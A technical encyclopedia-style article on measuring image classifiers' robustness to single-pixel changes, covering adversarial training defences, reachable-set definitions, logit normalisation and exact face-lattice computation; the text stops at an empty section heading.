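# Reachability-based measures of robustness to single-pixel changes in neural networks

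## Image classifiers, small changes to images, and defences

Reachability-based measures of robustness describe how much a neural network's output can change when its input varies within a stated range. In the single-pixel case, one pixel varies while the others stay fixed, and the measure is calculated from the set of all outputs the network can then produce. Researchers have used such measures to compare image classifiers that have different defences against deliberately altered images. The subject draws on adversarial machine learning, the study of how small changes to an input cause errors, and on the formal verification of neural networks, which aims to prove mathematically that certain errors cannot happen.

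### From pixels to a label

An image classifier is a program that assigns an image one label from a fixed list. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has ten labels, including cat, ship and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels and each pixel has three colour channels (red, green and blue), so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. Image files usually store each number as a whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers often divide by 255 so that the values lie between 0 and 1. A change of 8 on the original scale then becomes 8/255, or about 0.031, a size common in the literature.

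A neural network turns these numbers into scores layer by layer. In the standard definition, given in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018), each unit in a layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by fixed weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and then applies a simple nonlinear step. The most common is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. A toy network in the same survey has two inputs and no biases. For the input (0, 1), its first hidden layer computes 1, −2 and 1, which ReLU turns into 1, 0 and 1. The second hidden layer's weights turn those into 3, −2 and 8, which ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 8.

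Networks for images mostly use convolutional layers, which are linear operations where each unit takes input from only a small patch of the image and all units share the same weights. Many also use max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, often 2 × 2. Such a network is a linear function of its input as long as no ReLU switches on or off and the largest value in each block stays in the same position. Exact methods for computing the network's outputs rely on this.

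The last layer has one unit per class and no ReLU. Its outputs are the logits, the raw scores of the classes, and the network's label is the class with the highest logit. To read the scores as probabilities, a further step called softmax raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the sum of the results:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With logits of 2 for cat, 1 for dog and −1 for frog, softmax gives probabilities of about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. Softmax preserves the order of the classes, so it doesn't change the label.

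The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit of any other class. If the picture shows a cat, the margin here is 2 − 1 = 1, and the network misclassifies the image once the margin falls below zero. Doubling all three logits doubles the margin and raises the probability of cat to 0.88, but doubling the logits doesn't change the predicted label of any image. The size of a logit therefore means little without knowing the typical scale of that network's logits.

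A network with a single grey pixel x as its input shows how a margin responds to a change. Let it choose between classes A and B, with A correct, and let its logits be

zA = 1 − 2·ReLU(x − 0.2) + 4·ReLU(x − 0.6) and zB = 0.

At a starting value of x = 0.1, both ReLU terms are zero and the margin is 1. At x = 0.5, the first term subtracts 0.6, leaving a margin of 0.4.

The gradient lists how fast a quantity, such as the margin, changes as each input value rises. With one input, it is the slope, which here is 0 below x = 0.2, −2 between 0.2 and 0.6, and +2 above 0.6. The gradient describes only the immediate surroundings of a point, so it is 0 at the starting value even though raising the pixel to 0.5 removes more than half of the margin. Most attacks on classifiers use the gradient to choose how to change the image.

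### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

An adversarial example is an image that a network misclassifies after a change too slight to matter to a person. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an input that gets a wrong label while staying "imperceptibly similar" to the original, and notes that this phrase is hard to turn into a working definition. Researchers usually set a numerical bound on the change and count every image within the bound as similar enough.

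Two such bounds matter for single-pixel work. The L0 distance between two images is the number of pixels that differ, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any one value. In a grey image of four pixels with the values 0.20, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.90, raising the second pixel to 0.90 gives an L0 distance of 1 and an L∞ distance of 0.40. Shifting every pixel by 0.03, to 0.23, 0.47, 0.73 and 0.87, gives an L0 distance of 4 and an L∞ distance of 0.03. Which change is smaller depends on the distance used, and neither distance is the right one in general. For example, a single bright dot on a plain background may be easier to notice than a faint shift of the whole picture.

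*Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) treats a pixel as all the channel values at one location. Under this convention, changing the red, green and blue values of one pixel gives an L0 distance of 1, even though three numbers change. A test may also combine bounds by allowing one pixel to change and limiting the change in each of its channels to at most ε.

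Single-pixel changes are worth studying because they are the smallest possible changes in L0 and involve very few dimensions. If each channel may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps in either direction, one colour pixel has at most 17³ = 4,913 settings. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image may move that much, the number of possible images has about 3,780 digits. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017) add a geometric reason in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*: changing a few pixels explores low-dimensional slices of the input space, which gives a different view from attacks that explore a small ball around the image.

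Changing a single pixel can also cause an error. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan found in 2016 that strongly changing one randomly chosen pixel often caused networks to misclassify low-resolution images, though some of the altered values lay outside the normal range. Su and colleagues later used only valid colour values, with an evolutionary search to choose the pixel and its new colour. They changed the predicted label for 22.60%, 35.20% and 31.40% of the CIFAR-10 test images they tried on three networks, and for 16.04% of images from ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, on a fourth. All four networks were undefended designs of the time, so these rates are weak evidence about present models.

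These attacks put no limit on how much the chosen pixel's value can change. *One Pixel Attack* therefore tests large changes to one pixel, whereas the usual L∞ tests allow tiny changes to every pixel. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019) concludes that a network vulnerable to the usual attacks may resist a one-pixel attack, and vice versa.

### How the defences work

Ordinary training adjusts the weights of a network to lower a loss, a number that is large when the network does badly. For classifiers the usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability that softmax gives to the correct class. Adversarial training lowers the loss on altered images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, state the aim as a problem with two levels:

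minimise over the weights θ: the average of max L(θ, x + δ, y), where δ ranges over all allowed changes.

Here x is an image, y its correct label and L the loss. The inner part searches for the change to each image that most increases the loss, and the outer part adjusts the weights to keep the loss low under that change.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) approximately solves the inner maximisation problem. It starts at a random point within the L∞ bound. At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, moves every value by a fixed amount in the direction that raises the loss, and returns any value outside the allowed range to the nearest edge. With ε = 0.03 and a step of 0.02, a value that starts at its original 0.50 and rises at each step goes to 0.52, then to 0.54, which the projection cuts back to 0.53. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained the network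 on images produced by seven steps of size 2 within a bound of 8, on a scale of 0 to 255.

The search is not guaranteed to find the worst change. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images and found that the final losses were close together, without outliers. This is good evidence that other gradient-based searches would do little better, but, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge, isolated points with a much higher loss may still exist.

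TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues, starts from a split of the errors. Robust error is the share of images that the network gets wrong under at least one allowed change. It equals the natural error, on unaltered images, plus the boundary error, the share of images that the network labels correctly but that lie within ε of a change of label. The training loss has a matching pair of terms:

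L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x′)), where x′ ranges over all allowed versions of x.

The first term of the TRADES loss rewards the correct label on the original image x. The second penalises any difference between the network's outputs on x and on an altered version x′, and does not use the correct label. TRADES searches for x′ with PGD steps, starting from x plus a little random noise because the gradient of the second term is zero at x.

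The weight 1/λ in TRADES controls the trade-off between robustness and accuracy on unaltered images. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%, while accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64%. In these CIFAR-10 experiments, TRADES and PGD training both used small L∞ changes to the whole image, not large changes to a single pixel.

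Defensive distillation trains a network on an earlier network's class probabilities in order to shrink the gradients that attackers use. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that the method reduced attack success on a CIFAR-10 network from 87.89% to 5.11%, but later attacks defeated it.

### Robust classifiers in 2025 and 2026

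Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and continues to classify correctly under every allowed change. An attack can only estimate it from above, because a better attack may break images that survived the first. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, therefore runs a standard group of attacks called AutoAttack on each entry and also accepts results from attacks designed for a particular defence. Its "best known" figure takes account of both. These are its figures for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ bound of 8/255:

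| Network | Accuracy on unaltered images | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| PGD training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (bound of 0.031) | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| Leading entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The leading entry on the leaderboard is a very large network from 2024, trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. It still held first place in mid-2026, when *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) listed the rankings. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no model on the leaderboard newer than 2024.

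The choice of attack affects these numbers a good deal. Zhang and colleagues measured 56.61% for TRADES with 20 PGD steps and 56.43% with 1,000, a drop of only 0.18 points. AutoAttack, which combines different kinds of attack, lowered the figure to 53.08%. MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. That would put it first on CIFAR-10, but an attack adapted to it lowered the figure to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

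Proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, which complements the upper bound from attacks. One RobustBench entry from 2020, a five-layer network, has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack figure of 32.64%, so the bounds differ by less than half a percentage point. The trade-off is low accuracy on unaltered images, only 44.73% of which the network labels correctly.

Defended networks have more room for improvement on harder image collections. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the leading network on RobustBench correctly classifies 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% under attack. On ImageNet, with the smaller bound of 4/255, Bunzel reports 78.80% and 62.12% for the most robust model. That model also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.12% comes from AutoAttack alone, so it may be too high for the same reason as on CIFAR-10. Bunzel also compared defended networks with undefended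 ones of the same or a similar design. On average, the defended networks were less accurate on unaltered images, by 7.59 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.52 on ImageNet.

RobustBench ranks networks by their robustness to changes bounded in L∞ or L2 (Euclidean) distance and to common image corruptions. It has no ranking for changes to a single pixel.

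## What is measured when one pixel varies

Every single-pixel measure of robustness starts from a set of images. Take an image x₀, one of its pixels p and an allowed change ε. The single-pixel input set contains every image that equals x₀ except at p, where each colour channel may move by at most ε:

S(p, ε) = { x : |x(p, c) − x₀(p, c)| ≤ ε for every channel c, and x = x₀ at all other pixels }

For a grey image this set is a line segment. For a colour image it is a cube, because the red, green and blue values move independently. The reachable set contains all the outputs that the network f produces on these images:

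R(p, ε) = { f(x) : x in S(p, ε) }

*Output Reachable Set Estimation and Verification for Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Xiang, Tran and Johnson, 2017) defines the reachable set this way for input sets of any shape.

Two numbers summarise the reachable set when the outputs are logits. The largest output change is the greatest distance between the original output and any output in the set, and the largest margin drop is the original margin m(x₀) minus the smallest margin in the set:

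C(p, ε) = max ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ over x in S(p, ε)

M(p, ε) = m(x₀) − min m(x) over x in S(p, ε)

The network misclassifies some image in the set exactly when M is greater than m(x₀). C has no such threshold, because the output can change a lot without affecting the margin. For example, adding 5 to all ten logits of a CIFAR-10 network leaves the margin and the softmax probabilities unchanged. A small enough C still rules out an error, because the margin is the difference between two logits and each can move by at most C, so M is at most 2C. If C is a Euclidean distance, M is at most √2 · C, because a change of length C cannot move both logits by C.

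The one-pixel network from the previous section, with its pixel starting at 0.1, illustrates the definitions. Its margin equals zA, the logit of the correct class, because zB is always 0. As x rises from 0 to 1, the margin stays at 1 until x = 0.2, falls to 0.2 at x = 0.6 and rises back to 1 at x = 1. If the pixel may take any value in this range, the margin can take any value from 0.2 to 1, so the label is always A, and C and M are both 0.8. With ε = 0.3, the pixel can rise only to 0.4, where the margin is 0.6, so C and M are both 0.4.

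### Which pixel, how far, and within which colours

The maximum of M over all pixels corresponds to an attacker who can choose the pixel. An average over pixels is closer to a random fault, such as a defective point on a camera sensor. Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Convolutional Neural Networks*, compare networks on the most sensitive pixel of each image. Finding that pixel with certainty requires solving the problem for every pixel, or 1,024 times for a CIFAR-10 image. Ranking the pixels by gradient takes much less computation but can give the wrong order. The pixel in the example has a gradient of 0 at its starting value, so it would rank last despite its drop of 0.8.

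M cannot shrink as ε grows, because the larger input set contains the smaller one. In the example, M is 0 up to ε = 0.1, then rises by 0.2 for every 0.1 added to ε, and stays at 0.8 from ε = 0.5 onwards. A second network, with zA = 1 − 0.5·ReLU(x − 0.1) and zB = 0, also has a margin of 1 at x = 0.1. Its drop is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, against 0 for the first network, and 0.25 at ε = 0.5, against 0.8. Which network looks more robust therefore depends on ε. Instead of robust accuracy at one ε, *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends reporting a curve of the share of images that stay correctly classified as the allowed change grows. A curve of M against ε would serve the same purpose here.

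Valid colour values lie between 0 and 1, so a pixel value of 0.1 cannot fall by 0.3. Clipping removes out-of-range values from the input set. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (2025) includes the same limit in its definition of a few-pixel attack, which requires each colour pixel in the altered image to be a point in [0, 1]³. With clipping, ε = 1 allows the pixel to take any valid colour. This matches the one-pixel perturbation in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack* (2026), which is confined to one pixel position and has no separate bound on its size.

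Yang and colleagues give the range of each channel as [c − ε, c + ε], where c is the original value, and do not mention clipping. With ε = 1, this interval has length 2 and valid values fill half of it. With three channels, valid colours fill one eighth of the cube. In the example network, dropping the clipping at ε = 1 lets x reach 1.1, where the margin is 1.2, which no valid image produces. M stays at 0.8 in this case, but in another network the lowest margin could lie outside the valid colours. The measure would then show a failure that no valid image can cause.

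### Three earlier definitions

Xiang and colleagues defined the *maximum sensitivity* of a network F at an input x, for input changes of size at most δ:

ε_F(x, δ) = inf { e : ‖F(x + Δx) − F(x)‖ ≤ e for every Δx with ‖Δx‖ ≤ δ }

Here δ bounds the change in the input and ε_F bounds the resulting change in the output, both in the L∞ norm. The infimum is the smallest e that bounds the output change for every allowed input change, so maximum sensitivity is the largest output change when all input components may vary at once. If C also uses the L∞ distance, maximum sensitivity is at least as large as C for any single pixel with ε = δ. Earlier work had defined sensitivity as an average over inputs and weights. Xiang and colleagues rejected the average for safety verification because it can be small even when one input in the set causes an error.

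A second definition uses the width of a range. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018), in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, apply a function o to the network's output, for example one that picks out the probability of a single class. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds of o over an input set X′, the *reachability diameter* is

D(o, X′) = u − l

Their full notation also includes an ε, which is the error they tolerate in computing the bounds, not the change to a pixel. Given two networks for the same classification task, they call the one with the smaller diameter "strictly more robust" with respect to o and X′.

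The diameter depends on the input set but not on where the original image lies within it. In the example, the diameter over the full range is 0.8 whether the pixel starts at 0.1 or 0.5. If it starts at 0.5, however, the margin starts at 0.4 and can fall by only 0.2. Most of the diameter then comes from increases in the margin, which are harmless.

A small diameter doesn't guarantee correct labels either. A network whose margin ranges from −0.1 to 0.1 has a smaller diameter than one whose margin ranges from 4 to 5, but only the first makes an error somewhere in the set. A network that gives the same output for every image has a diameter of 0. To assess safety, Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska therefore choose a different o, the largest amount by which any class exceeds the original one. Apart from the computing tolerance, the network is safe on X′ if and only if the upper bound of this o is at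 most 0. For a correctly classified image, this means that M is at most the original margin.

The third definition is the closest to a single-pixel measure. Ruan, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, let t of the input values range over all of [0, 1] and hold the others fixed. On the resulting set X, the *subspace sensitivity* of class j is

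S(X, x₀, j) = c_j(x₀) − inf c_j(x) over x in X

where c_j is the network's confidence in class j, usually its softmax probability, and j is the label the network gives to x₀. With t = 1 and a grey image, this is the largest fall in confidence that one pixel can cause, with clipping and ε = 1. In a colour image, one free value is only one channel of a pixel. MNIST, a collection of grey handwritten digits, has images of 28 × 28 pixels, so 20 images with t = 1 give 28 × 28 × 20 = 15,680 separate problems.

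Subspace sensitivity does not depend on which class gains the confidence that the correct class loses. Suppose a network gives three classes the probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and the first class is correct. Changing one pixel can turn these into 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30, and changing another can turn them into 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The first pixel causes the larger fall in confidence, but only the second changes the label.

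These are the values for the example network when the pixel may take any valid value:

| Measure | Pixel starts at 0.1 | Pixel starts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original margin | 1 | 0.4 |
| Largest output change (here equal to maximum sensitivity) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Largest margin drop | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Reachability diameter of the margin | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Subspace sensitivity of class A | 0.18 | 0.05 |

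### Pooling the results

Comparing networks requires summarizing results over many images, and the choice of summary can change the ranking. Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska trained seven networks on MNIST images reduced to 14 × 14 pixels. They computed the diameter of a class probability for 20 images and four groups of eight pixels, or 80 diameters per network, and compared the networks with boxplots. Networks 5 and 6 ranked as the most robust. For one image of a 9 and one group of pixels, however, network 4 had the narrowest range, with the probability of the correct class staying between 94.2% and 100%. With network 7, changing the same pixels could lower that probability to 1.8%.

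A mean can also hide misclassifications. If one network has a margin drop of 0.1 on each of ten images, and another has a drop of 1 on one image and 0 on the other nine, both means are 0.1. But if every original margin is 0.5, only the second network makes an error. The share of images on which M does not exceed the original margin shows this difference, since it is 100% for the first network and 90% for the second. For images that the network originally classifies correctly, this share is the robust accuracy for single-pixel changes. It ignores the size of the drop, so a network that barely keeps its label counts the same as one whose output doesn't change.

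### The safe radius and the Lipschitz constant

The measures so far describe how the output changes for an input change of fixed size. The maximum safe radius is instead the largest distance from x₀ within which the label does not change. Ruan, Wu and colleagues use the L0 distance, which is the number of input values changed, and average the radius over a test set. The average for one small MNIST network was 2.1.

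For a single pixel, the safe radius is the largest ε at which S(p, ε) contains no error. The example network keeps its label at every valid value of the pixel, so nothing limits its radius. If zB is 0.3 instead of 0, the margin starts at 0.7 and reaches zero at x = 0.55, which gives a radius of 0.45. The largest output change and the largest margin drop are still 0.8. Two networks can therefore have the same values on both measures but different safe radii.

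An exact method for computing M can also be used to find the radius. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes the general procedure, which repeatedly tests the midpoint of the interval of possible ε values and discards the half that cannot contain the radius. The original margin alone predicts the radius less reliably. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) reports that the logit margin closely tracks the distance to the nearest error in some defended networks, but that in others the relation is weak and varies considerably between classes.

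A Lipschitz constant limits the slope of a function. It is a number K such that

‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖ ≤ K · ‖x₁ − x₂‖ for all inputs x₁ and x₂

The smallest such K for the example network is 2, its steepest slope, and C is at most Kε. At ε = 0.3 the bound is 0.6 and the true value is 0.4. At ε = 0.9 the bound is 1.8 and the true value is 0.8. The bound is loose because the network's output is flat at first and later turns back upwards, while Kε is calculated as if the slope were at its steepest throughout.

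*One-vs-the-Rest Loss to Focus on Important Samples in Adversarial Training* (2022) gives each logit its own constant. If L_y is the constant for the correct class and L_j is the largest constant for any other class, the margin can fall by at most (L_y + L_j)ε. A large margin or small constants can therefore guarantee that the label stays the same. In the example, the constants are 2 and 0 and the margin is 1, so the guarantee extends to ε = 0.5, although the label actually stays the same at every ε.

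*Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property* (2021) turns both ideas into conditions that a network either meets or fails. Standard robustness requires the output change to stay below a fixed δ for all inputs within ε of the original. Lipschitz robustness requires it to stay below L times the distance the input has moved, which is stricter when δ = Lε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.9, the example network meets standard robustness because its output changes by at most 0.8, which is below 0.9. It fails Lipschitz robustness because at x = 0.6 the output has changed by 0.8 and the input by only 0.5. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) points out that a counterexample to the weaker condition therefore also violates the stronger one, but the reverse is not always true.

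### Logits, probabilities and the problem of scale

Multiplying the weights and biases of the example network's last layer by 20 multiplies both logits by 20. Every image keeps its label and safe radius, but the largest margin drop rises from 0.8 to 16, which would wrongly suggest that the network had become twenty times less robust.

Probabilities give the opposite impression. Before the multiplication, the probability of class A falls by 0.18, from 0.73 to 0.55. Afterwards it falls by only 0.02, from almost 1 to 0.98. But a factor of 2 raises the drop to 0.28, so the drop does not shrink steadily as the factor grows. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) explains that a large factor pushes the softmax output towards certainty, while a small one flattens it towards equal probabilities. Near either extreme, the probabilities hardly change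 when the logits do.

The same compression appears in a trained network's output for an image of a 0 from the experiments of Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska. Varying eight pixels could lower the logit of the correct class from 11.806 to 7.007 or raise it to 13.403, while the probability could fall from 99.95% to 74.36% or rise to 99.98%. An increase of 1.6 in the logit thus adds only 0.03 percentage points to the probability. However, the probability range has the advantage of showing that the label is safe, because no other class can exceed 25.64% when the correct class keeps at least 74.36%. The range of a single logit cannot show this, because the other logits may have risen above it.

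Real networks often differ in the scale of their logits. *Caliber* (2026), a paper on adding noise to a model's outputs to make the model harder to copy, notes that the margins of a large CIFAR-10 network may be ten times those of a small one. Defences also change the scale. *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) found that the gap between the two highest logits is smaller in adversarially trained networks than in ordinary ones. Comparing raw logit changes could therefore favour the defended networks simply because their logits are closer together.

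Yu, Qin and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Evaluating Neural Network Robustness*, measured how much rescaling a network's last layer can distort a robustness score. Their score is the inverse of the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the network's outputs on the original image and on any allowed version of it, so a higher score means a steadier network. An undefended convolutional network scored 0.96. Multiplying its last layer by 100 lowered the score to 0.012, and dividing it by 100 raised the score to 1,677.8. The same design with the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues scored 39.6, so dividing one layer by 100 made the undefended network appear about 42 times as robust as the defended one.

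### What normalisation repairs and what it loses

Yu and colleagues remove the scale by dividing the logits by their largest absolute value, adding 1 to each, and dividing by the sum. The three versions of the undefended network then scored 58.3, 59.5 and 57.9, and those of the defended network scored between 177 and 184. The small remaining differences probably come from the gradient search for the largest divergence.

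This method's weakness is that the divisor changes with each output. In the example network, the logits (1, 0) at the start and (0.2, 0) at x = 0.6 both become (2/3, 1/3), so the normalised values don't show the first logit's drop from 1 to 0.2. Adding the same constant to every logit also changes the normalised values, although it has no effect on softmax.

Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the logits and divides by their standard deviation, so such a constant does not affect it. But its results depend on classes that play no part in the decision. *MixedNUTS* (2024) compares the logits (0.9, 1, 1.1) with (−2, 1, 1.1). The third class leads by 0.1 in both. After normalisation, its lead is 1.22 in the first case but 0.07 in the second, only because the first class has a much lower logit in the second case. With two classes, layer normalisation turns every pair of unequal logits into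 1 and −1, so the drop in the example disappears again.

The Difference of Logits Ratio, a loss for attacks from *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), has a similar limitation. Apart from its sign, it is the margin divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. Rescaling the logits or adding a constant to them does not affect it. It needs at least three classes, and it can change with the third-highest logit even when the margin stays the same. For the logits 5, 3 and 1, the ratio is 2/4 = 0.5. If the last logit falls to −3, the ratio drops to 2/8 = 0.25, though the margin is still 2.

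A divisor that stays constant while the pixel varies avoids these distortions. *Caliber* divides M by each network's median margin over a set of validation images. This makes networks of different scale comparable and preserves the relative size of the drops within each network. However, the result no longer shows whether a particular image changes label, because that image's margin may be far from the median.

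Dividing M by the original margin of the same image restores that information. The ratio M/m(x₀) exceeds 1 exactly when the input set contains an error, and in the example it stays at 0.8 when the logits are multiplied by 20. However, the ratio is unstable close to the decision boundary. An image with a margin of 0.01 and a drop of 0.05 has a ratio of 5 and can dominate a mean, so a median, or the share of ratios above 1, is a better summary.

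| Output used in the example | Drop with the original logits | Drop with logits multiplied by 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of A (equal to the margin) | 0.8 | 16 |
| Softmax probability of A | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Probability of A as normalised by Yu and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Margin after layer normalisation | 0 | 0 |
| Margin divided by the original margin | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Yang and colleagues write that they normalised the logits "into [0,1]" before comparing networks, but they give no formula. Softmax would fit that description, and so would rescaling each output so that its lowest logit becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. This rescaling would reduce the drop in the example from 0.8 to 0.

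## Computing the reachable set exactly

A ReLU network's outputs at finitely many values of a pixel determine the largest output change and the largest margin drop over the pixel's whole range. This works because the input set divides into linear regions, and the network is a single linear function on each.

The input to a ReLU is a linear function of the pixel as long as no earlier unit switches. It therefore crosses zero at a flat boundary, which is a single value for a grey pixel and a plane for a colour pixel. These boundaries and the limits of the allowed range divide the input set into polytopes, which are shapes with flat sides and finitely many corners. For a grey pixel, the polytopes are intervals and the corners are their end points.

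### Why the extremes lie at corners

Let v₁, …, vₖ be the corners of one linear region. Every point x in the region is a weighted average of them, x = Σ λᵢvᵢ, with weights λᵢ that are at least 0 and add up to 1. Because the network f is linear there, f(x) is the same weighted average of the outputs f(vᵢ). The triangle inequality then gives

‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ Σ λᵢ ‖f(vᵢ) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ maxᵢ ‖f(vᵢ) − f(x₀)‖

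The largest change in output over the region occurs at one of its corners, because a convex function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner. This holds for any norm, whether or not the original image x₀ lies in the region.

The margin is the smallest of the differences between the correct class's logit z_y and the other logits:

m(x) = min (z_y(x) − zⱼ(x)) over all classes j other than y

Each difference is linear on the region, and the minimum of linear functions is concave. Hence m(x) ≥ Σ λᵢ m(vᵢ) ≥ minᵢ m(vᵢ), so the smallest margin also occurs at a corner. Comparing the corners of all regions gives the exact values of C and M.

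The example network has two ReLUs, which switch at x = 0.2 and x = 0.6. If the pixel may take any value from 0 to 1, there are three linear regions and four corners:

| Corner x | ReLU(x − 0.2) | ReLU(x − 0.6) | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 |

The smallest margin is 0.2 and the original margin is 1, so M is 0.8. Testing only the two ends of the range would miss this drop, because the margin is 1 at both ends.

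Some measures require checking points other than the corners of the linear regions. Suppose that on a single linear region from x = 0 to x = 1, the correct class has the logit 1 and two other classes have the logits x and 1 − x. The margin is 0 at both ends but 0.5 in the middle, where the two wrong classes tie. Checking only the corners finds the smallest margin but misses the largest, so computing the reachability diameter of the margin requires extra cuts wherever the runner-up class changes. The softmax probability of the correct class is lowest at a corner, because its reciprocal, Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − z_y), is convex on each region and therefore largest at a corner.

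For a network with a single hidden layer, a program can list every possible corner of the linear regions without constructing the regions themselves. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) proves that with three free inputs, as for a colour pixel, the network's maximum output lies at a point where three planes meet, each of them a ReLU boundary or a side of the box of allowed inputs. A network with 32 ReLUs has 38 such planes, counting the six sides, which gives 8,436 sets of three. Soltanalian's program computes where the planes in each set meet, discards points outside the box and evaluates the network at the rest. On 44 networks, its results agreed with those of a separate optimisation program to within 8 × 10⁻¹⁵.

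With 1,000 ReLUs, the same list has about 169 million entries. In a deeper network, the boundaries of later units bend wherever an earlier unit switches, so there is no fixed list of planes to combine. Exact methods for deep networks therefore build the regions layer by layer.

### Face lattices

Yang and colleagues pass the whole input set through the network, cutting it into pieces as they go. For each piece, they store the positions of its corners and its face lattice, which lists all its faces and shows which faces contain which others. A colour pixel's cube has 27 faces in this sense: 8 corners, 12 edges, 6 squares and the cube itself. *Reachability Analysis for Feed-Forward Neural Networks using Face Lattices* (2020) had introduced the technique for ReLU networks without convolution or pooling.

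A linear layer with weights W and bias b moves each corner v to Wv + b and leaves the containment record unchanged. Convolution and batch normalisation are also linear, so the same rule applies. Changing the three values of a colour pixel can change thousands of values in a convolutional layer's output, but an uncut cube still has only eight corners to move.

The program checks the sign of a ReLU's input at every corner of a piece to find out whether the ReLU's boundary, where the input is zero, crosses the piece. If no corner is negative, the ReLU leaves the piece unchanged. If no corner is positive, the ReLU sets the corresponding coordinate to 0 at every corner. The program has to cut the piece only when it has both positive and negative corners. Many other exact methods solve an optimisation problem instead of checking signs, which takes much longer.

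Yang and colleagues illustrate the cut with a tetrahedron whose corner 1 is positive and whose corners 2, 3 and 4 are negative. It takes four steps:

1. Find the faces that cross the boundary. The edges 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4 each have one corner on either side. Every larger face that contains one of these edges crosses as well, which adds three triangles and the tetrahedron itself.
2. Cut those faces. Each edge yields a new corner, each triangle a new edge, and the tetrahedron a new triangle. The new faces inherit their containment relations from the old ones.
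3. Separate the original faces into a positive and a negative group by the signs of their corners.
4. Attach the new faces to both groups. The results are a smaller tetrahedron around corner 1 and a second piece with six corners.

The ReLU then sets its coordinate to 0 throughout the negative piece, and the program applies the next ReLU in the layer to both pieces. To save time, it skips any ReLU whose boundary does not cross the piece.

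In the example network, the input set is the segment from 0 to 1. The first layer computes x − 0.2 and x − 0.6, which moves the segment's endpoints to (−0.2, −0.6) and (0.8, 0.4). The first ReLU's boundary cuts the segment at (0, −0.4), where x = 0.2, and the second's cuts it at (0.4, 0), where x = 0.6. Both ReLU inputs are negative on the first piece, so it shrinks to the point (0, 0). The output layer computes the margin 1 − 2h₁ + 4h₂ from the ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂. The margin is 1 on the first piece, falls from 1 to 0.2 on the second, and rises back to 1 on the third.

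Max-pooling has different boundaries, which lie where two inputs to a block are equal. A 2 × 2 block has four inputs, so it has six such boundaries, one for each pair. The program cuts the piece along one of these boundaries, drops the smaller input on each side, and repeats until one input remains. This takes three comparisons with two outcomes each, so one block can produce up to eight pieces, even though only four inputs can be the largest.

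For each piece, the program also keeps the corners of the linear region it came from. Each ReLU or max-pooling cut divides the piece and its linear region in the same proportions, so every output corner has a matching input corner, and the program can trace an error back to the pixel values that cause it. Suppose zB in the example is 0.3 instead of 0. On the region from x = 0.2 to x = 0.6, the margin falls from 0.7 to −0.1 and reaches zero seven eighths of the way along, at x = 0.55. On the next region, it returns to zero at x = 0.65. The network makes an error at every value between these two points and nowhere else in the range, so the calculation finds every altered image that causes an error, whereas an attack usually returns one.

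### A grey pixel as a line segment

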